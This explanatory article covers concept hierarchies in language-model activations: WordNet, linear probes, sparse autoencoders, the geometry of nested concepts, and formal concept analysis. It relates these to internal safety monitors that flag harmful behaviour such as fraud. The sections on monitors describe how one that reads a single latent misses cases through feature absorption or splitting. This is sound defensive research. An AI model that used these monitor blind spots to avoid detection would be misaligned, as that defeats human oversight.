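# Concept hierarchies in language model representations and their use for oversight

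## What a concept hierarchy is and why a monitor might need one

A concept hierarchy orders concepts from general to specific. The more general concept in a pair is the parent, the more specific one is the child, and everything that falls under the child also falls under the parent. For example, every owl is a bird, and every bird is an animal. Biologists, librarians and dictionary makers have long sorted their material this way, and researchers now use the idea to study language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models turn text into long lists of numbers as they process it, and many human concepts correspond to recognisable patterns in those numbers. Some of these patterns seem to be nested in the same way as the concepts.

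The nesting could matter for safety. A monitor is a system that reads a model's outputs, or the numbers inside it, and flags suspected harmful behaviour. The simplest internal monitor checks for each concept on a list, with no record of how the concepts relate. If the pattern for fraud fails to appear on some kinds of fraud, this monitor will miss them. A monitor that also has a record of the narrower concepts under fraud might still catch them.

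### Trees, graphs and lattices

The best-known hand-built hierarchy of English is WordNet, a database that the psychologist George Miller began at Princeton University in 1985. It groups words into sets of synonyms, one set for each meaning, and links the sets by relations such as "is a kind of". By 1995, it held more than 118,000 word forms and more than 90,000 meanings (Miller, 1995, *WordNet*). Linguists call the more general term in an is-a pair a hypernym, so "tree" is a hypernym of "maple". The relation is transitive. A sugar maple is a maple, a maple is a tree, and a tree is a plant, so a sugar maple is a plant. Princeton has stopped developing the database, but a successor, Open English Wordnet, is still maintained and released its latest edition on 31 December 2025. Researchers can check the hierarchies they find in language models against WordNet, which people wrote before anyone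 studied the inside of a model.

In HyperDic, an online dictionary with the same kind of links, the *fraud* page puts fraud under crime, and puts mail fraud, identity theft, election fraud and swindling under fraud. It also lists two other meanings, a person who makes deceitful pretences and a piece of trickery, each with a different parent. Because the hierarchy organizes meanings rather than words, a detector for the crime has to do more than respond to the word "fraud".

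In a smaller example, closer to what a monitor would look for, the parent concept is "fraud" and its children are "phishing email" (a message that tricks its reader into giving up passwords or bank details), "fake invoice" and "romance scam". "Phishing email" also falls under "impersonation", because the sender poses as a bank, an employer or some other trusted party.

```
                  fraud                     impersonation
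                /   |   \                      /
            /       |       \              /
        /           |           \      /
romance scam   fake invoice   phishing email
```

The part of the drawing under fraud would be a tree, in which no concept has more than one parent, if it didn't have the line from impersonation to phishing. Miller observed that a set of synonyms usually has only one hypernym, which makes the nouns of WordNet close to a tree. Harmful behaviours fit a tree less well. In a tree, phishing would have to go under either fraud or impersonation, and a monitor for the other parent would miss it.

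With the extra line, the drawing is a directed acyclic graph. Its lines run from general to specific and never lead back to their starting point, and a concept may have several parents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for its evaluation because allowing several parents better reflects what generalisation means. It also leaves out redundant lines. If crime stands above fraud and fraud above phishing, the graph needs no direct line from crime to phishing.

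A lattice is a stricter kind of ordering, in which any two concepts have one most specific concept above them both and one most general concept below them both. The drawing is not a lattice, because nothing is above both fraud and impersonation. Adding "deception" at the top would fix that, and adding an empty concept at the bottom, which covers no cases, would give romance scams and fake invoices a concept below them both. If fake invoices also counted as impersonation, because they pose as bills from a real supplier, then phishing emails and fake invoices would both be below fraud and impersonation, and neither would be more general than the other. A lattice would then need another concept just above these two, such as "fraud by impersonation", to be the most general concept below both fraud and impersonation. Turning an ordering into a lattice can therefore mean adding combinations that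 nobody had thought to name, which leaves more concepts to keep track of.

### Activations, features and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token, often several thousand numbers long, by adding its results to the vector from the previous layer. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. One can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

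A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations, and researchers usually model it as a direction in that space. Write h for an activation and φ for the direction that corresponds to fraud. The product φ·h measures how far the activation points along that direction, and so estimates how strongly the model represents fraud at that token. On this picture an activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions,

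h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where the weights α change with the input. The name for this idea is the linear representation hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, treat it as a useful approximation and not as a law. In its favour, adding a direction to a model's activations can change its behaviour in the expected way. Against it, researchers have found features that spread over several interacting parts of the space, which no single direction captures.

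Single numbers in the vector would be easier to read than directions, but a single neuron, one unit of the model, often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation, also still a hypothesis, is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles.

When someone can name a concept in advance, the direct way to find its direction is to train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier fitted to the model's activations on labelled examples of the concept. To build one for fraud, a researcher collects texts that do and do not involve fraud, records the model's activation vector h for each, and fits a weight vector w and a number b so that the score w·h + b is high for the texts that involve fraud and low for the rest. A monitor can then raise an alarm whenever the score passes a threshold.

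An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about fraud, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also rely on something that merely accompanies fraud in the training examples, such as talk of money. Barez and colleagues consider the missing causal evidence tolerable in a safety filter, whose purpose is to detect rather than explain. Relying on accidental cues is harder to accept, because the filter could flag honest letters from a bank and miss frauds that never mention money.

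### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train, without labels or a list of concepts, to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a large set. Papers call these units neurons, features or latents. "Latent" is the safest name because it distinguishes the SAE's unit from the property that the language model represents, and the two may match poorly.

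The SAE has two halves. Its encoder turns an activation h into a list of latent values z, usually a much longer list than h itself, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ of the original:

z = ReLU(E(h − c) + b)

ĥ = Dz + d

E and D are matrices, and c, b and d are vectors of constants. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a latent is either inactive or has a positive strength. Each column of D is the direction that one latent contributes to the rebuilt activation. An SAE is therefore an attempt to find the directions φ and weights α of the linear picture without specifying them in advance.

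Training adjusts these numbers to make a loss as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared distance between h and ĥ is the reconstruction error. ‖z‖₁ is the sum of all the latent values, and λ sets the weight of that sum in the loss. Without this penalty, the SAE could use a little of every latent on every token, and the latents would be no easier to interpret than the original numbers. The loss penalizes the sum instead of the number of active latents, which would be more direct, because that number changes in jumps and the usual training method needs a slope to follow. Penalizing the sum also pushes latent values down even where the concept is plainly present. A popular variant, the Top-K SAE, drops the penalty, keeps only the K largest latents for each token, and trains on reconstruction error alone. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the common range for K.

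The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per token. A lower L0 means a sparser representation. In a Top-K SAE, L0 cannot exceed K.

The latents of a trained SAE have no labels. To interpret one, researchers look at the texts on which it is most active and describe what they share. They increasingly use another language model for this because there are too many latents for people to examine. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list some found in general text, including "Byzantine Empire", "Meningitis symptoms" and "Dangers of Bleach and Ammonia". They argue that SAEs are better at discovering concepts nobody thought to specify than at detecting known ones. In one comparison they cite, across 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, a classifier trained on SAE latents did no better than one trained directly on the activations. An ordinary probe is therefore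 a serious alternative for detecting fraud, which is a known concept with plenty of examples.

The standard loss does not reward any order among the latents, so it yields a flat feature list, a set of latents (or probes) that a monitor reads one by one, with no recorded relations between them. Grandien and colleagues point out that such lists become harder to navigate as they grow, and that changing a model's behaviour through them requires finding and adjusting many latents at once.

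### How a monitor that reads one latent can miss a case

A child concept implies its parent by definition, but a detector for the child can fire when the detector for the parent does not. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies, and a latent as the set of inputs on which it is active. All phishing emails are frauds, so the set of phishing emails lies inside the set of frauds. Whether every input that activates a phishing latent also activates a fraud latent depends on how training went.

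Grandien and colleagues call this requirement activation implication. They measure it by taking the inputs on which a child is active and calculating the share on which its parent is also active. Suppose a phishing latent is active on 200 texts, and its parent, a fraud latent, is active on 150 of them. The share is 0.75, and the other 50 texts violate the requirement. The fraud latent is not necessarily wrong on those 50, because some may be genuine bank letters that activate the phishing latent by mistake. The requirement applies only from child to parent, so a romance scam should activate the fraud latent but not the phishing latent.

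If the implication always held and the child latents caught every case of their own concepts, a monitor could cover all three kinds of fraud by reading only the fraud latent. But suppose a model drafts a message that poses as a bank and asks customers to confirm their card numbers. The phishing latent is active, but the fraud latent could stay at zero because the phishing latent also represents the general concept on this input, which researchers call feature absorption. Alternatively, the SAE could have only narrow latents and none for fraud as a whole, which they call feature splitting, so that the latent someone labelled "fraud" covers little besides invoices. In both cases, the monitor raises no alarm.

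With the hierarchy, the monitor could instead count fraud as present when the fraud latent or any latent below it is active. This would catch the message, but it would also raise an alarm whenever a child latent activates on a harmless input. If the thresholds are unchanged, the false alarm rate (the share of harmless inputs that trigger an alarm) can only stay the same or rise.

A monitor could also catch the message without a hierarchy. A flat list would work if it happened to include the phishing latent. A linear probe for fraud might also work, because absorption is a fault in the SAE and the activation itself may still contain the information. The case for a hierarchy is stronger when there are too many latents for anyone to pick out the right ones by hand. Barez and colleagues list choosing which of millions of features to watch as one of the open difficulties of monitoring a model's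 internals.

### Three separate questions

To show that a model holds a concept hierarchy, researchers would have to find a regular relation between its activation patterns for phishing and fraud that unrelated concepts lack. They would also have to show that this relation reflects meaning and not just the fact that the two words often appear together.

Tools may fail to recover a hierarchy that the model does represent. For example, an SAE trained on an orderly representation can break the order through absorption or splitting. Tools can also produce a hierarchy that the model doesn't have, because a method built to output a hierarchy will output one from almost any data. Zhang and colleagues warn that a lattice computed from an SAE reflects the geometry of the SAE's latents, which need not match human meanings.

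Testing whether a recovered hierarchy helps catch harm requires comparing a monitor that uses the hierarchy with one that uses a flat list or a probe, on harmful cases and with both set to the same false alarm rate. Good agreement with WordNet would not be enough, because WordNet covers mostly everyday vocabulary and because a hierarchy can be correct and still add nothing to a good probe.

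## How nested concepts are laid out in activation space

A language model that represents "animal" and "bird" as vectors could use the angle between them to encode that a bird is a kind of animal. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) predicted what the geometry should look like and tested the prediction on more than 900 concepts. They concluded that the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a step at right angles to it. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025, where critics presented evidence that random lists of words produce the same right angles.

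### Concepts as vectors

Park and colleagues study the last layer, where the model turns its activation h into a prediction of the next token. Every token y in the vocabulary has a fixed vector γ(y), its unembedding vector, and the product h·γ(y) is the token's score. The model converts the scores into probabilities with

P(y) = exp(h·γ(y)) / Σ exp(h·γ(y′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding a vector v to h therefore changes the log-odds of token y₁ over token y₀ by v·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), whatever the preceding text was.

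The scores do not settle the angles between vectors. If someone stretches the space of unembedding vectors in one direction and shrinks the activations to match, every score stays the same but the angles change. Park and colleagues choose coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it describes, lie at right angles. They call the corresponding way of measuring lengths and angles the causal inner product, and they estimate it by whitening the unembedding vectors:

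g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

Subtracting the mean puts the centre of the vocabulary at zero. Multiplying by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix then gives the cloud of tokens the same spread in every direction.

In this framework, each concept has a set of tokens. The set for "mammal" includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". A concept is subordinate to another if its set is contained in the other's, much as formal concept analysis orders concepts by the objects they cover. A vector represents "animal" if adding it to an activation makes animal words more likely without affecting unrelated concepts or the relative likelihood of different kinds of animal. A vector that also made mammal words more likely relative to bird words would combine "animal" and "mammal".

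Park and colleagues prove from this definition that every animal word has the same product with the animal vector and that, for a suitable choice of origin, every other word has a product of zero. The value shared by the animal words gives the vector a natural length. Earlier work had supplied only directions, but adding or subtracting concepts is meaningful only if their vectors also have lengths.

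Three dimensions are enough for a small example. The table shows the products of three concept vectors with the whitened vectors of three tokens.

| | "dog" (2, 2, −2) | "owl" (2, −2, 2) | "table" (0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal (2, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| mammal (2, 2, 0) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| bird (2, 0, 2) | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Adding the animal vector to an activation raises the log-odds of "dog" over "table" by 4, which multiplies the odds by about 55. It doesn't change the odds of "dog" over "owl".

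The step from animal to mammal is (2, 2, 0) − (2, 0, 0) = (0, 2, 0). Its dot product with the animal vector is 0, so the two are at right angles. Park and colleagues prove that this must happen whenever exact concept vectors exist. Adding the step shifts probability between mammals and other animals. By definition, adding the animal vector must not change that balance, so the animal vector can have no component along the step. The difference between the mammal and bird vectors, (0, −2, 2), is at right angles to the animal vector for the same reason. In a longer chain, each step down is at right angles to the step before it.

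The mammal and bird vectors both contain the animal vector, so they are not at right angles. Their cosine similarity is 0.5, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles.

Park and colleagues represent a category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish}, as a polytope (the many-dimensional version of a polygon) whose corners are the vectors of the values. Three values form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron. Each corner is the animal vector plus a step perpendicular to it, so the whole shape is perpendicular to the animal vector. They also suggested that sparse autoencoders should learn a parent concept and the steps away from it instead of a separate, overlapping vector for every concept. Later designs adopted this idea.

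All of this depends on exact concept vectors existing, and Park and colleagues do not expect training to produce them. Finding out whether real models come close requires experiments.

### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B. This small open model from Google has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and represents each one in 2,048 dimensions. For each concept, they fitted a vector so that the projections of the concept's words onto it are nearly equal and well away from zero.

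To check that the vectors captured more than the words used to fit them, the researchers fitted each concept's vector on 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. The theory predicts that a word's dot product with the vector, divided by the vector's squared length, will be 1 for these unseen words and 0 for random words. The averages were close to these values for most concepts. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, which turned every concept into a random list, the average for the unseen words fell to about 0. The words of a typical WordNet concept therefore share a direction that a random list lacks, which is good evidence that the model represents the concepts. The test doesn't show whether the model also represents their nesting.

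Park and colleagues measured the cosine between each parent vector and the step to its child. It was close to 0 across the noun and verb hierarchies, and the results for nouns were similar in LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta. These nearly right angles depend on whitening, since the cosines were no longer close to 0 when the researchers only centred the vectors.

The researchers also added the difference between two parent vectors to the activation. The plant-to-animal vector raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. The standard deviation of the second change was 1.2, so many individual word pairs did shift, in both directions. At the last layer, the change in log-odds is just the dot product of two vectors the researchers already had, so the result follows from the geometry and is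 little evidence of how the model processes text.

### Why random concepts pass the same test

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the original code on three cases that should not have shown this structure. They made up five categories, each containing around a hundred unrelated objects, and they tried emotions, where they expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions. They also replaced the trained unembedding vectors with random ones. The right angles appeared in all three cases, and both the nonsense categories and the random vectors also formed polytopes.

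Whitening explains part of this. If a vocabulary had no more tokens than the space has dimensions, whitening could put all the tokens at right angles, and any invented hierarchy would then pass. For example, suppose three tokens are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a made-up parent concept contains all three while its child contains only the first. The parent vector is the average of the three, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and the child vector is (1, 0, 0). The difference between them is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), and its dot product with the parent vector is 0.

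Gemma-2B has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so whitening cannot separate them completely. Most of the remaining separation comes from high dimension, because the cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.02 for n = 2,048. Polytopes arise even more easily. With only a few random points in thousands of dimensions, each point almost certainly lies outside the shape that the others span, which makes it a corner. Polytopes on their own are therefore not evidence of learned structure.

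The result for emotions is less damaging to the theory than the other two. Under Park and colleagues' definition, any word outside a concept should have a product of zero with the concept's vector. A joyful word should therefore score zero on sadness, just as "table" does, and a negative score would have counted against the theory.

Park and colleagues were aware of the problem and included their own controls. In one, they replaced each parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine moved far from 0. Unrelated vectors would produce the same result, so this control offers little reassurance. If a child vector c and a random parent r are at right angles and equally long, the dot product of the step c − r with r is −‖r‖², which gives a cosine of about −0.71 whether or not the model is trained.

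Shuffling the unembedding vectors is a better control. With complete word lists, the right angles remained after shuffling, which supports the critics. An appendix to the paper shows that even random vectors give right angles if the child's word list lies inside the parent's. Park and colleagues then drew 70% of the words separately for each concept, so that some of the child's words were missing from the parent's list. The shuffled vectors now gave cosines of around −0.2, while the real ones stayed near 0. This is because the real vectors for bird words share a direction that a sample of them still captures, and shuffled vectors have no such shared direction.

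The random lists that Golechha and colleagues used would presumably fail this version of the test, but passing it does not show that the parent is a real concept. Suppose the bird vector is (2, 0), the furniture vector is (0, 2), and someone defines a parent that covers both. With simple averages, the parent vector is (1, 1), the step from parent to bird is (1, −1), and their dot product is again 0. Holding out words does not change this, because birds and furniture are both real classes. A convincing control would therefore keep the sizes and overlaps of the word lists, hold out some of the words, and include false parents made by combining real classes.

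Similarity between siblings is more informative than similarity between parent and child. In the WordNet data, concepts with the same parent, such as mammal and bird, had clearly similar vectors. Shuffling removed this similarity but not the similarity between parent and child. In the furniture example, the two siblings have a cosine of 0, so a test of sibling similarity would show that the parent is false.

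### Word statistics as the source of the hierarchy

Similar siblings could simply reflect how people use words. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words close together in WordNet also tend to appear close together in text. For each pair of words i and j they compute

M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

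where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding both words in the same short window of text, and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if the words were independent. M is 0 for independent words and positive for words that appear together more often than chance. On average it falls roughly exponentially with d, the number of links between the two words in the hierarchy:

f(d) = α·exp(−βd)

With the fitted values α = 1.967 and β = 1.235, this gives 0.57 for a parent and child, 0.17 for two siblings, and 0.01 for two words four links apart.

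These numbers matter for geometry because of word2vec, an older method that gives every word one fixed vector. Its vectors are, to a good approximation, built from the leading eigenvectors of the table of M values. Each eigenvector is a pattern of positive and negative numbers over the words, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the total variation between word vectors follows that pattern. Nava and Wyart illustrate the consequences with a small tree of organisms:

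```
              organism
             /        \
         plant        animal
         /   \        /    \
    flower   tree   bird   fish
```

The eigenvectors of a seven-by-seven table of the fitted f(d) show the hierarchy. The largest eigenvalue is about 3.47, and its eigenvector has the same sign for all seven words. The eigenvector for the next eigenvalue, 2.71, is positive for plant, flower and tree and negative for animal, bird and fish. The next two eigenvectors share the eigenvalue 1.80 because the two halves of the hierarchy have the same shape. One separates flower from tree, and the other separates bird from fish.

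Nava and Wyart prove that the leading splits run from coarse to fine in any complete binary tree, provided f is positive and decreases with distance. The principal components of the word vectors, the directions in which the vectors vary most, therefore separate the broadest branches first.

To test the prediction, they sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each top-level word. They compared the leading eigenvectors that the kernel predicts with those from word2vec and from the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. Both sets of vectors matched the prediction much better than versions with shuffled labels. This held for trees of organisms, trees of cognitive concepts and trees from the other eligible roots. In Gemma, the match was similar with and without whitening, so whitening cannot explain the match.

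They also built artificial vectors from the kernel alone and repeated Park and colleagues' measurement. The steps from parent to child were again nearly perpendicular to the parent. A table of word statistics can therefore reproduce the central result without a language model.

Nava and Wyart call the hierarchy real and robust. They argue that it needs no special mechanism for representing hierarchies, because ordinary learning from text produces it. The model may still use the hierarchy.

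The origin matters for a monitor because co-occurrence only roughly indicates which concepts fall under which others. "Phishing" and "bank" often appear together, although neither is a kind of the other. Romance scams and fake invoices are both frauds, but if people rarely write about them in the same passage, the theory predicts only a weak shared direction. The evidence also comes from a favourable vocabulary, since Nava and Wyart left out ambiguous words. They studied one fixed vector per word, whereas a monitor reads activations that depend on context.

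### The same geometry at earlier layers

Park and colleagues' whitening procedure works only at the last layer, and they left the geometry of the internal layers as an open question. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied every layer of 44 models, 25 for images and 19 for language. They represented each concept by the average activation of its members and took the relations between concepts from WordNet. The cosine between child and parent averaged about 0.72, and the step from parent to child was nearly perpendicular to the parent. The steps from a parent to two of its children had a cosine of about −0.30. This pattern held throughout the layers.

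Averaging could produce much of this pattern, so these figures are weaker confirmation than they appear. When the step from parent to child is exactly at right angles to the parent, the cosine between child and parent equals the ratio of their lengths, so a value of 0.72 means that the parent vector is about 72% as long as the child's. Averages of random vectors also get shorter as the group grows. If half of a parent's members belong to the child, random vectors give a right angle and a cosine of 0.71. The negative cosine between siblings could also come from averaging. If a parent is the average of four children and the four steps are equally long, their average cosine is −0.33 because the steps must sum to zero.

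How far this applies depends on whether each parent's average includes its children's members, and on what share of the parent's members each child has. If a child has only a tenth of its parent's members, random vectors would give 0.32, so a measured 0.72 would be informative. Shang and colleagues report no comparison with random concepts alongside these three figures.

Their comparison between models has a better control. After rotating one model's space to align it with another's, they checked whether the direction from one concept to another, such as from cat to dog, was the same in both. The average cosine was 0.91 between language models and 0.49 between a language model and an image model, although some of the image models had learned from captioned pictures. In a similar test on individual inputs, untrained networks showed almost no agreement, so training does produce a shared arrangement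 of concepts. The result fits Nava and Wyart's explanation, since language models that learn from similar text would also learn similar word statistics.

### Recovering a parent, steering it and moving its ancestors

Geometry alone cannot show whether a model relies on the hierarchy to make predictions. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* with a method called Linear Hierarchical Encoding, which also handles names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth".

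Given a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of", the method takes the activation for "Tokyo" at an earlier layer and the activation for "Japan" at a later one, and measures how small changes in the first affect the second. Averaging over many examples gives a linear map from children, such as Tokyo, to parents, such as Japan. Running the map backwards turns each parent into a direction among the activations of its children, for example a "part of Japan" direction. The researchers fitted separate maps for each level of the hierarchy in five domains: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They used two Llama models and two Qwen3 models, and kept only the facts that a model already answered correctly.

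They first tried to recover the parent from the child's activation by choosing the parent whose direction had the largest product with that activation. This succeeded for 75% of the test cases in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 55% for a standard linear classifier. Across the four models, accuracy was 74–84% with the correct labels and below 2% when they shuffled the parents within a domain and level. Random labels fail this test, so it addresses the objection about random concepts more directly than a right angle can.

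The method sometimes reads a concept correctly at one level of the hierarchy but not at the next. For Llama 3.1 8B, it placed the dolphin under Cetacea, the group of whales and dolphins, but then under fish instead of mammals. It also placed the Chinese city of Leping in India, but correctly in Eastern Asia.

Steering the parent was harder than recovering it. The researchers subtracted the direction of the true parent, added the direction of another, and counted a success if the new parent became more probable than the old one. This worked in 56% of cases in Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.14% for random directions of the same size. But results varied widely. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the method recovered the parent in 80% of cases, but steering succeeded in only 12%. For research topics, steering succeeded in only 12–19% of cases in all four models. As with the fraud probe, reading a parent from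 an activation does not show that the model uses it.

The directions that worked for steering also depended on the domain. A single map for all five domains recovered 66% of parents in Llama 3.1 8B, but its steering rate was only 36%. When Sakata and colleagues applied a map from one domain to another, steering dropped sharply but recovery often did not. Although each domain's concepts were arranged in a similar way, one general "is a kind of" direction seems unlikely to work for every domain. A map fitted to places, for example, might work poorly on kinds of fraud.

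The hardest test was whether an edit kept the rest of the hierarchy consistent. The researchers changed only a place's direct parent, then asked the model separately about its higher ancestors. Moving Tokyo from Japan to China should leave it in Eastern Asia and Asia, while moving it to France should change both. The table gives the success rates for places in Llama 3.1 8B.

| New direct parent | Parent changes | Region | Continent |
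|---|---|---|---|
| Same region | 42% | stays: 85% | stays: 85% |
| Another region, same continent | 32% | changes: 55% | stays: 85% |
| Another continent | 30% | changes: 56% | changes: 63% |

In one successful case, an edit that moved the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco also made Northern Africa more probable than Western Asia, and Africa more probable than Asia. Across all domains, Linear Hierarchical Encoding produced the required changes in 30–45% of cases, compared with 20–26% for a simpler method that used the average activation of each parent's children as its direction. The simpler method preserved ancestors that should stay the same slightly more often, at 86–87%, but mostly because its edits changed so little.

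In the last row of the table, the continent changes more often than the direct parent does. The direction for Morocco may already contain information about Africa, as it would if the two words often appeared together. This explanation is likelier than a chain in which the new country changes the region and the region then changes the continent, which would not produce this order. Sakata and colleagues therefore claim only that edits affect ancestors in aggregate, not that an edit rewrites a complete tree inside the model.

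Park and colleagues used only one parent where WordNet lists several, and Nava and Wyart reduced WordNet to a tree before measuring distances, so every concept in their data has a single parent. How models lay out a concept with several parents, such as phishing, which is both fraud and impersonation, remains untested in this line of work.

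## Formal concept analysis and the lattice of attribute directions

Phishing belongs under both fraud and impersonation, so a hierarchy of harmful behaviours has to let a behaviour have more than one parent. Formal concept analysis (FCA), a branch of mathematics that Rudolf Wille and colleagues in Darmstadt developed in the early 1980s, allows this. It derives a lattice of concepts from a table of which objects have which attributes, so nobody has to define the concepts beforehand. Bo Xiong of Stanford University has applied FCA to language models, first to the words a model predicts (with Steffen Staab) and then to a model's activations.

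### From a table to a lattice

The starting table is called a formal context. Ganter, Rudolph and Stumme write it as (G, M, I) in *Explaining Data with Formal Concept Analysis* (2019), where G is the set of objects, M is the set of attributes, and I is the set of pairs (g, m) in which object g has attribute m. In this example, the objects are five messages, and a cross marks each attribute a message has.

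| | deceives for gain | poses as someone else | asks for account details | asks for payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phishing email | × | × | × | |
| fake invoice | × | | | × |
| romance scam | × | | | × |
| parody post | | × | | |
| honest invoice | | | | × |

Two derivation maps lead from rows to columns and back. For a set of objects A, the set A′ contains the attributes that all of them share. For a set of attributes B, the set B′ contains the objects that have all of them:

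A′ = {m ∈ M : (g, m) ∈ I for every g ∈ A}

B′ = {g ∈ G : (g, m) ∈ I for every m ∈ B}

The fake invoice and the romance scam share two attributes, deceiving for gain and asking for payment. No other message has both, so the second map takes these attributes back to the same two messages. A formal concept is a pair (A, B) with A′ = B and B′ = A. The set of objects A is its extent and the set of attributes B is its intent. The fake invoice alone is not an extent, because the romance scam has exactly the same attributes. Separating them would require another column in the table, such as "claims to be in love".

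To list the concepts by hand, one writes down the extent of each attribute, adds every intersection of these extents, and adds the set of all objects. This gives seven concepts. FCA does not produce names for them, so the names in the first column are an interpretation.

| Possible name | Extent | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| any message | all five | none |
| fraud | phishing email, fake invoice, romance scam | deceives for gain |
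| impersonation | phishing email, parody post | poses as someone else |
| payment request | fake invoice, romance scam, honest invoice | asks for payment |
| phishing | phishing email | deceives for gain, poses as someone else, asks for account details |
| payment fraud | fake invoice, romance scam | deceives for gain, asks for payment |
| no message | none | all four |

One concept is below another if its extent is a subset of the other's, or equivalently if its intent contains the other's. More specific concepts therefore have fewer objects and more attributes.

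```
                   any message
               /        |        \
  impersonation       fraud       payment request
               \     /     \     /
              phishing    payment fraud
                     \    /
                   no message
```

Phishing is directly below both fraud and impersonation. In a tree, two concepts can share a case only if one is above the other. Fraud and impersonation share the phishing email, but fraud also covers the fake invoice and impersonation also covers the parody post, so neither can go above the other. A tree would have to drop the line connecting phishing to one of them.

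The meet of two concepts is the most general concept below both, and the join is the most specific concept above both:

(A₁, B₁) ∧ (A₂, B₂) = (A₁ ∩ A₂, (B₁ ∪ B₂)″)

(A₁, B₁) ∨ (A₂, B₂) = ((A₁ ∪ A₂)″, B₁ ∩ B₂)

The double prime means applying both maps in turn. The meet of fraud and impersonation is phishing. Its intent includes asking for account details, which is in neither parent's intent, because the only message in the overlap happens to ask for them. Joins can be very broad. Impersonation and payment fraud have no attribute in common, so their join is "any message", which includes the honest invoice. A monitor that replaced the two concepts with their join would also flag that invoice.

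The table also implies that every message asking for account details is a fraud, which is true of these five messages but not in general. Adding an honest bank form that asks for account details would remove the implication, create an eighth concept, and give phishing a third parent. Ganter and colleagues point out that a lattice can be only as correct and complete as its table. The number of concepts in a lattice may also grow exponentially with the size of the table.

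Researchers have also applied FCA to brain recordings. In *Conceptual Alignment with Formal Concept Analysis*, Priss describes work by Endres and colleagues in which the objects were stimuli shown to a macaque and the attributes were the responses of single neurons in its visual cortex. The lattices contained recognisable concepts, such as round items and heads seen from the front. Priss stresses that the lattice is a model of the data and does not suggest that the brain computes one. Similarly, a lattice that describes a language model's representations need not be something the model computes.

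### Filling the table from a model's predictions

In *From Tokens to Lattices*, Xiong and Staab (2025) worked with BERT and related masked language models, an older kind of model that learns by filling in missing words from the text on both sides of the gap. They used sentences such as "The ___ is an animal that can ___". For each behaviour, they filled in the second gap and recorded the probability the model gave to each animal's name in the first, which produced a table of probabilities. They used three wordings for each subject and took either the average or the maximum probability across them.

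FCA needs a yes or a no in each cell. Xiong and Staab took the logarithm of each probability p, rescaled the whole table to run from 0 to 1, and marked a cell as a yes if it passed a threshold α:

(log p − min log p) / (max log p − min log p) > α

If the logarithms in a table run from −12 to −2, a cell at −5 rescales to 0.7, which counts as a yes at a threshold of 0.6. This rescaling worked best at about that threshold. The lattice then follows from the table as in the fraud example, with no further training of the model.

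They tested the method on official languages of regions, behaviours of animals and symptoms of diseases. The models had to decide which concepts each object falls under, which requires the object to have all of a concept's attributes. They measured performance with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of yes answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found). The comparison method used the distance between the object's and attribute's vectors. The last column gives the F1 from answering yes in every cell of the table. This is only a rough guide to chance, since some concepts require several attributes.

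| Dataset | Objects × attributes | Cells that are yes | Best F1 | Vector distance, same model | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official languages | 165 × 45 | 2.6% | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Animal behaviours | 354 × 25 | 40.3% | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Disease symptoms | 122 × 33 | 6.8% | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

The result for languages is strong. In a separate ranking test, BERT-base ranked the correct answer first in 75% of cases, against 25% for vector distance. The result for animals is much less impressive, because so many of the cells are "yes" that a method with no knowledge of animals would do nearly as well. With BioBERT, a model trained on biomedical text, vector distance scored slightly higher on animals (0.632 against 0.631).

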